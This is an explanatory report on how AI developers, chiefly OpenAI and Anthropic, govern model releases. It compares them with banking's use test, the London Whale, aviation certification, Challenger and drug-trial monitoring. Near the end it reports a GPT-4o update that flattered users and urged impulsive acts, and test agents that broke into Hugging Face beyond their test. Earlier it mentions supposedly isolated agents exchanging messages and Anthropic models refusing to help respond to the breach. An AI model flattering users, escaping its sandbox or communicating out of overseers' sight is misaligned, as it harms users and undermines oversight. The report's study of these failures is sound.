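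A year later, two states made the committee part of a formal agreement. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and wanted a structure that would let it raise money more easily. Since October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure "safety will be prioritized". Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview published in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. The agreements still matter because OpenAI can't now remove those powers without breaking a promise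 to two states.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI's compliance with the agreements paragraph by paragraph. The five people who signed the assessment come from two advocacy groups and are not neutral. They call the restructuring "a major loss for the public", though they also credit OpenAI on several points. The table shows the provisions that matter most for a launch.

| What OpenAI agreed to | Rating by Not For Private Gain | Known record |
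|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Compliant | The nonprofit still holds the special shares that give it this power |
| On safety and security, directors consider only the mission, with no regard to shareholders' financial interests | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the company's charter, but the year's incidents raise doubts about whether directors follow it |
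| The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release | Compliant | Kolter testified to two formal requests for a delay |
| The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and may observe the company's board meetings | Presumed compliant | Kolter remains in the role |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | The support agreement is secret, and nobody outside knows of any staff dedicated to oversight |
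| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year | To be determined | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 |
| The company reports publicly every year on its progress towards the mission | To be determined | The first report was due around late October 2026 |

The mission-only rule is stricter than ordinary public benefit status. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Suppose a two-week delay would cost either company $50 million and slightly reduce the risk of a cyberattack. Anthropic's directors could weigh the $50 million against the lower risk, but the mission-only rule bars OpenAI's directors from doing so.

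The rule bars directors from counting shareholders' profits as a reason to launch, but they could get around it in two ways. First, they could class the release date as a commercial matter rather than a safety one, since OpenAI has not published how it defines "safety and security" issues. Second, they could argue that the launch serves the mission, because the revenue pays for safety research or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the customers. A director could sincerely believe this, and the rule doesn't specify how cautious directors must be.

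### Two requests for a delay

In the same late-2025 interview, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever delayed a release, saying its proceedings were confidential, according to The Independent. He testified about this in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, according to a transcript excerpt quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which also caused delays, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

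This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive presentations. A sworn statement about particular decisions also carries more weight than a policy document, which can only describe what ought to happen. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or for how long. A three-day delay to finish a report would count as one of the two, and so would a two-month delay because a model had failed a test. The lack of pushback could mean the executives respected the committee, or that it asked for little.

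The committee's power comes close to making a safety evaluation binding, because executives who want a launch apparently can't override the committee's decision on their own. But no published rule sets out in advance which results should lead to a halt. If a model fails a test, Kolter's committee can stop the release, ask for another filter, or accept the company's explanation. It could bind itself by approving the pass marks before testing starts and announcing that a model below them will not be released.

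OpenAI's written rules, in its *Preparedness Framework*, date from April 2025, before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework doesn't mention the nonprofit committee's agreed power to require safeguards or stop a deployment, or even that OpenAI now consists of two organisations.

### Overlapping boards and missing staff

Almost everyone on the nonprofit's board also sits on the company's board, so if the nonprofit's directors removed the company's directors, they would mostly be removing themselves. OpenAI argues in *Our structure* that sharing directors lets the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoids fragmented governance. This has some merit, because a director who attends the company's meetings hears about a launch early, while a separate board might learn of it from a press release. But the same director has to set aside the company's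 sales forecasts when making safety decisions.

Some directors have closer ties. The OpenAI Foundation announced in July 2026 that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, would join both boards. Both firms are customers that OpenAI profiles on its website, according to Not For Private Gain. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreements, adds that D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. These ties mean that few of the directors could be completely indifferent to a delay, though they don't prove that any director has ever knowingly or carelessly let an unsafe model through.

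The shortage of staff may matter more. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit has hired people to give away money, but as of September 2026 it had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe oversight. Still, his wording suggests that he doesn't see checking the company as the nonprofit's main job.

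The committee may have helpers whom OpenAI has never mentioned, or it may borrow the company's testers. Borrowed testers know the models well, but they depend on the executives for their pay and promotion. They may also move to other jobs. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. If even the team's existence is in dispute, outsiders can hardly tell who prepares the committee's evidence.

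Some OpenAI staff noticed as early as May, two months before the Hugging Face breach, that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. That is sensible, but one question is whether the committee itself should have known. It failed as an overseer if it heard the warnings and did nothing. If nobody told it, the company's reporting failed, and a veto would not have helped.

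### What has changed since

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He will be a non-voting observer on the company's board, making him the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. He led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and has tested frontier models for the American government. He has promised to take no part in the government's model evaluations or in any of its work related to OpenAI.

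The appointment came about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls it the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. That criticism is fair on the numbers, but the committee badly needed a member who can read a test report and see what the testers left out, and Christiano can do that.

Christiano is also unlikely to offer empty reassurance. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and he wants the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee would still have to publish much more to meet that standard.

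Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the annual report to say when the committee had delayed or halted releases, how it had learned of safety incidents, and how much money and staff it had. No press coverage of a first report seems to have appeared since the October deadline. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, and could ask the same questions with more authority.

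The public also can't tell what the committee did about GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI delayed in late September. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and credited the company's high safety standards. The committee may have asked for the delay, agreed with it, or learned of it afterwards.

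In October, a week after OpenAI dismissed them from their safety research jobs, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. The three researchers said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to a CNBC report relayed by Reporter.gr in *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a committee without its own staff depends heavily on employees willing to bring it bad news.

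Commercial pressure on the directors is also growing. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue nearly 20 per cent below its internal outlook and hopes to list on the stock market next year, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The mission-only rule exists for this situation, but the directors may now see a launch delay as a threat to the company rather than the nuisance it would have been in a good year.

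### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets outsiders elect and remove some of the company's directors through a special class of shares. The trust has places for five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company designed the trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic. At first the trustees chose one of five directors, and that number was set to rise to a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on how to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

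Anthropic's trust can't veto a launch. If executives wanted to release a model that had failed a test, the trustees could object, and they could replace the directors who let it happen. That could take weeks, and the model would be on sale by then. The trustees' influence depends on having chosen good directors beforehand, and on those directors knowing that they could lose their seats. OpenAI's committee can act on a particular release, but most of its members sit on the board of the company that wants to sell the model. A developer could instead give a disinterested committee, with its own staff, the right to approve each major release.

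Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and has since gone public. According to the filing, the trust will elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder who stays has one vote on how to use that share. So investors who wanted faster launches could not vote out the trust's directors, and neither could the founders in an ordinary election.

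Critics have long questioned whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can be overruled. Before the company's listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to a provision that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The blogger thezvi read the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, with no particular focus on AI safety.

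Requiring both the founders and the employees to agree makes an override difficult, since many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worry about AI. This safeguard would be weakest when everyone inside the company agreed that a launch was safe and only the trustees doubted it. The founders and employees also hold shares that would gain from the launch.

### Google and Meta

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have ordinary boards. Neither company is a public benefit corporation or has a trust or nonprofit above it. Their directors may still refuse a dangerous launch, and can justify the refusal to shareholders by pointing to lawsuits, fines and lost customers. A refusal that protects people outside the company at the shareholders' expense is harder to justify.

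Founders control Meta and Alphabet through shares with extra votes. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg held about three-fifths of the votes at Meta, where he is chief executive and chairs the board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half at Alphabet. If Meta's directors blocked a model that Zuckerberg wanted to release, he could replace them at the next election. A founder with that much power could also insist on caution, and impatient investors could not stop him. But the decision would still depend on his judgement, which nobody on the board could overrule.

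The *Caremark* duty still applies to these boards. In July 2025, a trial began in Delaware over whether Meta's directors had failed to oversee how the company handled users' data. The two sides settled on the second day, seven years after the scandal that prompted the lawsuit.

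## How do banks and safety-critical industries make risk results decide?

A board that can stop a launch still depends on the risk estimates that reach it. Bank supervisors faced a similar difficulty in the early 2000s, when they decided to let large banks use their own risk estimates to calculate their required capital. Capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses, is expensive, so a bank gains by underestimating its risks. The supervisors therefore added the use test, which lets a bank calculate its capital from its own estimates only if it also relies on them to run its business.

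### The use test in banking

The test comes from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors whose standards countries write into their own rules. For each borrower, a bank estimates the probability of default, the amount the borrower would owe at that point, and the share of it the bank would lose. Suppose a bank lends a shipping firm $1 million, with a 2 per cent chance of default within a year and a 40 per cent loss if that happens. The expected loss is:

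$1 million × 2 per cent × 40 per cent = $8,000 a year

The interest rate has to cover this $8,000. If the bank cut its estimate of the default probability to 1 per cent, it would need less capital. But if it also set its interest rates with that estimate, it would charge for a loss of only $4,000 and lose money on loans like this one.

The Basel Committee's *The IRB Use Test* (2006) says supervisors may check whether a bank uses its risk estimates in areas such as loan approval, pricing, lending limits and staff pay. The committee wants this internal use to put "continuous pressure" on the quality of the estimates. For example, if a loan officer's bonus depends on interest income minus expected losses, the officer will object to an estimate that is too high, because it makes good customers look unprofitable. The officer may keep quiet about one that is too low, but the finance department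 will notice when defaults exceed the forecast.

Under the test's one firm rule, a bank may not keep a rating system purely to satisfy the regulator. Otherwise, supervisors use a lot of judgement. The estimates must play an essential role in the bank's decisions, but not necessarily the main one. A bank may price a ten-year loan with a ten-year estimate and calculate capital with a one-year estimate, as long as it documents and can justify the difference. It can also fall short in one area, such as pay, and still pass overall. Supervisors may worry if the bank uses poorer data for its capital figures than for its own decisions, or if nobody at the bank would notice the estimates getting worse. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026), published on 1 January, keeps these principles almost word for word.

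European insurers face a similar test. Article 120 of the EU's Solvency II directive, headed *Use test*, requires an insurer to show that its internal risk model plays an important role in its decisions. The insurer must also calculate its capital requirement about as often as it uses the model for other purposes, so a model run only once a year for the regulator would probably fail. The board must ensure that the model still fits the company's risks. British insurers have much the same obligation under the *Use Test* part of the Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook.

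The EU's more detailed rules add nine conditions. *Support of decision-making and integration with risk management*, published by the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, reproduces them as they stood in April 2024. Directors must regularly discuss the model's results, and the insurer must use the model to assess the effect of important decisions. The condition closest to a release rule is that the results "trigger risk management actions where relevant". The phrase "where relevant" allows some discretion, but an insurer whose results had never triggered any action would have trouble arguing that it met the condition.

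### Whether a use test would suit AI developers

The use test needs loss data. Thousands of a large bank's loans default, enough to reveal a bad estimate. The Basel Committee came to trust banks' models less where there was little data. After the financial crisis, it concluded that banks could not model some credit risks reliably enough to set capital, according to Banking Day's *Basel Committee to limit use of IRB*. Central Banking's *Basel Committee restricts bank options for internal modelling* reports that the committee proposed to ban the use of these models for loans to other banks and to companies with assets above €50 billion. These borrowers rarely default, so banks have little data for checking their estimates. AI developers could collect data comparable to banks' loss records on fraud and common cyberattacks, but they have almost none on catastrophes.

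The test also works only if the supervisor can reward a bank for passing. A bank that passes can use its own figures, which often lets it hold less capital. An AI developer would get no such reward.

Larch also wouldn't lose money from an attack on a hospital the way a bank does from a bad loan, so using its estimate more widely inside the company would not, by itself, make anyone want it to be accurate.

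Larch could recreate some of the missing pressure by requiring its sales pitches and its safety report to use the same test results. Its sales staff want to tell security firms that the model is excellent at finding weaknesses in networks, while its product team would like the safety report to describe the model as a poor hacker. If both relied on the same results, Larch would lose customers by understating the model's ability. This would keep Larch honest about that ability, but not about how many criminals there are or how well the filters work.

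### Validation and effective challenge

Banks also have their models checked by people who did not build them. The main US guidance on this was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Validators check whether a model's assumptions and data make sense, then compare its outputs with actual outcomes. They should normally do this before the bank uses the model, although the guidance allows exceptions for urgent business needs, with tighter controls in the meantime. The bank keeps monitoring the model afterwards because customers and markets change.

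The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who can get the model changed. They need the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the company to be heard.

At Larch, a validator might ask why the risk model assumes that only 40 criminal groups would try to attack hospitals. After the launch, the validator would compare the predicted number of attempts with the number that the filters caught. If the prediction was far too low, the validator would need the authority to stop Larch from using the same risk model for its next release.

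The 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. That exclusion matters less than it seems for release decisions, because a developer's estimate of the damage criminals might do with a generative AI product is itself a fairly conventional statistical model.

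AI developers have plenty of people with the expertise to challenge a risk estimate, and some data, mainly on everyday misuse, for comparing predictions with outcomes. Reviewers with the authority to enforce their conclusions are harder to find. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had risk limits, risk models and a group that reviewed the models, but it still lost at least $6.2 billion on one portfolio in 2012. The losses came from London traders in its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. They traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. Their positions were so large that the press called the unidentified trader behind them the "London Whale". The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *JPMorgan Chase Whale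 Trades* (2013) reconstructs what happened from emails and recorded phone calls.

In December 2011, the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank needs. Banks usually do this by selling risky positions. The traders estimated that selling would cost $400 million to $516 million, according to a letter to bank regulators from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2013). Instead, they bought more derivatives, hoping to offset the ones they had. The portfolio tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

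One of the limits applied to value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose in a day in ordinary markets, here with 95 per cent confidence. In January 2012, the portfolio pushed VaR over both the office's limit and the bank-wide limit for four days in a row. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was among those who received the report.

Instead of selling, the office rushed through a new VaR model that one of its managers had requested the previous summer to get lower figures. The bank's Model Review Group approved it while questions about it were unresolved. On its first day, the new model cut the office's VaR by half. With measured risk halved, traders could hold twice as much under the same limit, and they kept buying. The model turned out to rely on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand and that had errors in their formulas. In May the bank brought back the old model,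 and the VaR figure nearly doubled.

The office broke its other limits too. Between January and April, staff recorded more than 330 breaches of limits and warning levels. By mid-April, one measure of the portfolio's sensitivity to market changes was more than 1,000 per cent above its limit. Managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received routine reports of the breaches and a notice about the new VaR model, but made no inquiries until the press wrote about the trades.

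Another model came much closer to the final loss. In late February, it estimated the office's possible loss over a year of severe market stress at $6.3 billion, more than three times its estimate seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager in the office called the result "garbage". He later testified that it had been accurate, which the letter to regulators emphasizes. The match with the final loss was partly luck, since the estimate was for a very bad year and markets in 2012 were fairly calm. The traders also kept buying after the estimate. But someone should have investigated why the estimate had tripled in seven weeks, whatever the exact figure.

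The bank used this stress model only to calculate capital, not for daily risk management. That supports the use test, because staff found it easy to dismiss a number they didn't use in their daily work. But daily use can also create pressure to change a model. The bank used its VaR model every day, and traders wanted it changed because it limited what they could buy. Nobody in the office gained from a higher figure, so all the pressure was to lower it.

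A strong review group might have resisted. Regulators later found that JPMorgan was using 40 VaR models that its own reviewers had rejected. The reviewers often couldn't get the documents they asked for, and in one case they didn't tell senior management. An AI developer could fail in the same way by rewriting a hacking test after its model exceeds the limit. The new test might be better, as the traders believed their VaR model was, but the people who want the launch are in a poor position to judge.

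### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk among three groups, called the three lines of defence. People who run the business, such as traders, are the first line and manage the risks they take. Risk managers and compliance staff are the second line, and they help the business and challenge it. Internal auditors are the third line, and they are independent of management and tell the board whether the first two lines are managing risk properly.

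*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) assigns these jobs within an AI developer. Research leads and product managers would be the first line, under executives such as the chief technology officer. A chief risk officer would lead the second. Schuett would avoid giving second-line work to existing ethics or safety teams because they rarely see risk management as their job. In 2022, the big technology companies already had internal auditors, but they often neglected harm to society. Smaller laboratories usually had no internal auditors.

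There is little evidence that the three lines model works. Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk, though in a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In one study of German multinationals, managers of audited units reported a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, though these were only their impressions.

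Critics also say that risk managers can be too close to the people they oversee. In the London Whale case, for example, the man who called the $6.3 billion estimate "garbage" managed risk for the office that made the trades. Critics add that several layers of control create a false sense of security, because each group assumes that another has checked.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes a narrower and more convincing case for internal audit. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer's methods. The auditors could ask why the company left out a test, sit in on discussions of the results, and check whether staff follow the company's safety framework or merely tick boxes. Employees could also bring concerns to them. Internal auditors could make a large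 difference to part-time directors with no known staff of their own, like those on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

Auditors can slow the company down, be won over by management, and may lack the skill to spot a bad test. Audits are also usually yearly, while *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could launch between audits. The paper suggests auditing different things at different intervals. Checks on a model's dangerous abilities go out of date quickly and need scarce specialists. It costs less to check who approves releases and who can override a refusal, and the results stay valid longer because those arrangements seldom change. A permanent head of audit could hire outside experts for the technical work.

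Internal audit doesn't need loss data, stable products or a regulator, so developers could introduce it now. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that they had. Developers paid outsiders to test models and certify their security, but hardly anyone seemed to check whether the companies followed their own frameworks. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are asked to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does the assessment.

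### One in a billion

Public authorities set aviation's limit of about one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures. The Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, apply it to each type of failure separately. The figure began with the safety record of earlier aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators then assumed that an airliner had about 100 systems failures that could destroy it:

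1 in 1 million × 10 per cent ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

The number is rough, but nobody at the manufacturer can waive it to meet a delivery date. Manufacturers still have some influence over which number applies, because they help rate the severity of each failure, and less severe failures have looser targets. Boeing rated an unintended activation of new flight-control software on its 737 MAX as "major" in normal flight, two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. The guideline for a major failure is about one in 100,000 per flight-hour, 10,000 times looser than for a catastrophic one. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI developer that decides for itself whether a model is "High" or "Critical" could likewise choose an easier standard.

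AI developers lack nearly everything this method needs. Aircraft makers know from millions of hours of use how often valves and sensors fail, and a certified design stays largely the same for years. Frontier models have no parts with known failure rates, and developers replace them within months. Models also face attackers who look for weak points, while valves fail through ordinary wear. As of October 2026, neither the United States nor the EU required developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model.

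Aviation also has a rule that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. Developers could adopt this rule without any statistics. Under it, Larch could not rely on one filter to stop criminals from using its model to hack. It would have to show that an attacker who got past the filter would still face another obstacle, such as account checks or monitoring.

### The night before Challenger

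NASA's space shuttle programme had skilled engineers and formal launch reviews. Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints relied on rubber rings to hold in hot gas. On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers argued that the rings might not seal properly in the cold. They rightly advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

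NASA officials objected during a conference call, and Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately. One of its senior managers told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, Thiokol recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer". Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when reviews normally required proof that it was safe. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard that Thiokol had first advised against launching.

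Better use of the data would have helped the engineers. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission looked at all the flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 at 66 °F or above, and on all 4 at 63 °F or below. This evidence would have made the reversal much harder to defend, though 24 flights could not have proved that a cold launch would fail.

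The engineers' advice was not binding, because managers under pressure from a customer could withdraw it in half an hour without telling anyone higher up. A developer can prevent this without loss data or a regulator. It can write down who may reverse a safety recommendation, require them to give reasons, and send the board both the original recommendation and the reversal. OpenAI already has part of such a system because it records its advisory group's recommendations.

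### How drug trials stop

Large drug trials often have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians from outside the company. Neither the company nor the doctors treating the patients know who is getting the drug and who the comparison treatment. The committee does, and it compares the two groups at set times. A document agreed at the start sets how large a difference should lead the committee to recommend stopping the trial.

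The threshold has to allow for repeated checks. If a drug has no effect and the committee checks five times, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm during the trial is about 14 per cent. This is below the 23 per cent for five independent tests because each check includes the earlier patients. One common rule therefore requires evidence at the first of five checks that chance alone would produce only about 1 time in 200,000, and relaxes this to about 4 per cent at the last. Committees often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. Larch would risk the opposite error, a false pass, if it retested a failed model until it passed.

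For example, such a committee monitored Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, in about 15,000 patients. By late 2006, 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. That crossed the limit set for deaths, so the committee recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer ended it and abandoned the drug at once, even though it had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib and its chief executive had praised the drug to investors two days earlier.

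The committee could only make a recommendation, and the decision was Pfizer's. But if Pfizer had continued the trial, it would have had to explain to regulators and the doctors running it why patients were still getting a drug that seemed to be killing them. Pfizer's executives also couldn't argue against the result as it emerged, because they hadn't seen it.

AI developers can copy parts of this. They already run controlled trials of how much a model helps people, and an outside committee could hold the results until the end. After a limited release, the committee could track incidents and recommend suspending access if the number of incidents passed a limit set beforehand. That would work only for models on the developer's own servers, and it would work better for fraud than for a rare catastrophe, where the first recorded death might be one of thousands. A drug company also has a strong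 reason to respect its trial's committee, because it needs a regulator's approval at the end of the trial.

### A use test for AI releases

The following five checks are inferred from these industries' rules and failures. No regulator has adopted them for AI. An assessor, perhaps the internal auditor, could apply them to a developer's past releases as well as its written policy.

1. **The same results serve safety and business.** The developer uses one set of capability results to decide on releases, limit customers' access, plan security spending and describe the model to buyers. It explains any differences in writing. A company that advertises a brilliant hacker and reports a harmless one to its safety committee fails.

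2. **Each important result has a consequence fixed in advance.** Before testing starts, the developer writes down which scores will delay a launch, restrict access or send the decision to the board. The assessor then looks for launches where this happened. If no result has ever changed a release, the developer has to show that none should have.

3. **Nobody moves the limit during a breach.** While a model is over a limit, the developer may not change the limit, the test or the risk model without approval from someone who doesn't answer to the product team. The board sees the old and new figures side by side.

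4. **Someone independent can say no, and the board hears it.** A qualified person who didn't build the model or the tests can block the use of a bad estimate. If executives overrule that person, the original objection reaches the board unedited before the launch.

5. **Predictions meet outcomes, and pay depends on both.** The developer records how much misuse it expects and compares this with what happens. Executives who launched in breach of a limit, or on an estimate they had reason to distrust, lose part of their bonus even if no harm follows.

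## What happened when test results stood in the way of a launch?

These checks can be applied to only a few past AI releases. Nearly all the well-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in most of them the company itself supplied the main evidence.

### Two disputes over a joint review

In late 2022, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tried an early version of the model on some users of its Bing search engine in India. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve such deployments first but had not approved this one. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the board heard about the trial through reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft at first denied that the trial had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had used an early GPT-4 without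 prior review and said approval had come afterwards.

No test result stopped Microsoft's launch, because the people who should have seen the results never received them. An approval given after the public has the model also can't prevent much. OpenAI's directors were no better informed. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that one of them learned of the skipped review from an employee in a corridor, after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Nobody is known to have faced consequences.

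Hagey also describes a disagreement over GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model didn't need the joint board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied having said so. This could have been an honest misunderstanding, but outsiders can't tell whether it was.

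A company can launch a model without overriding its safety board if the board never reviews it. If Larch's product team can call a new model "a minor update", it may avoid the test. A release rule therefore has to name the person who decides which models need a review, and that person shouldn't be in charge of the launch.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

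OpenAI published its account of the decision on 2 May. The new version had done well in formal tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, so they had only their impressions to weigh against the good scores. The company launched the new version because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision. It began restoring the old version on 28 April, which took about a day.

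No written limit covered flattery, including in version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI had published ten days earlier, so the testers' doubts were only advice. The only public account of what they said comes from OpenAI, though a company has little reason to invent a warning it ignored.

OpenAI promised to change its procedure and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. The promise gives more weight to testers' judgement, but it doesn't set a threshold for how concerned they must be to block a launch.

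### Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview

A month later, Anthropic had a worrying result in an area where it did have a written rule. In one trial before the release of Claude Opus 4, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while plans by those who also had the model scored 63 per cent. Anthropic couldn't say whether Opus 4 had crossed its capability threshold, which concerned help for people with basic technical training, but it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models.

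Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 14 May 2025, left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company announced no delay and released the model on 22 May under its third safety level, with filters against requests about such weapons and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

This is the clearest case of a preset rule shaping a release. Anthropic had written down both the threshold and the stricter safeguards before it tested the model, and it treated doubt as a reason to apply them. But eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard in version 2.2, so it no longer covered some kinds of theft by insiders. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic could have met the older standard in time.

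In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, although it said its policy did not require this. The company said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws. It gave access only to about a dozen large companies and some 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software.

In June, Anthropic released a safer version. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product management, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Safety may not have been the only reason for restricting Mythos Preview, since the model was expensive to run and a small group of users needs much less computing power than the general public. The test results are still a good explanation, because Anthropic chose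 partners who could repair the flaws rather than simply the customers who would pay most.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's largest case began with an accident involving other models. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to turn software flaws into working attacks, when hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and on a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week later, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the attack, but they refused, so it used a Chinese open-source model instead.

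OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Developers often use an estimate of a model's abilities to decide how closely to watch it, so a bad estimate can weaken both the test and the precautions around it.

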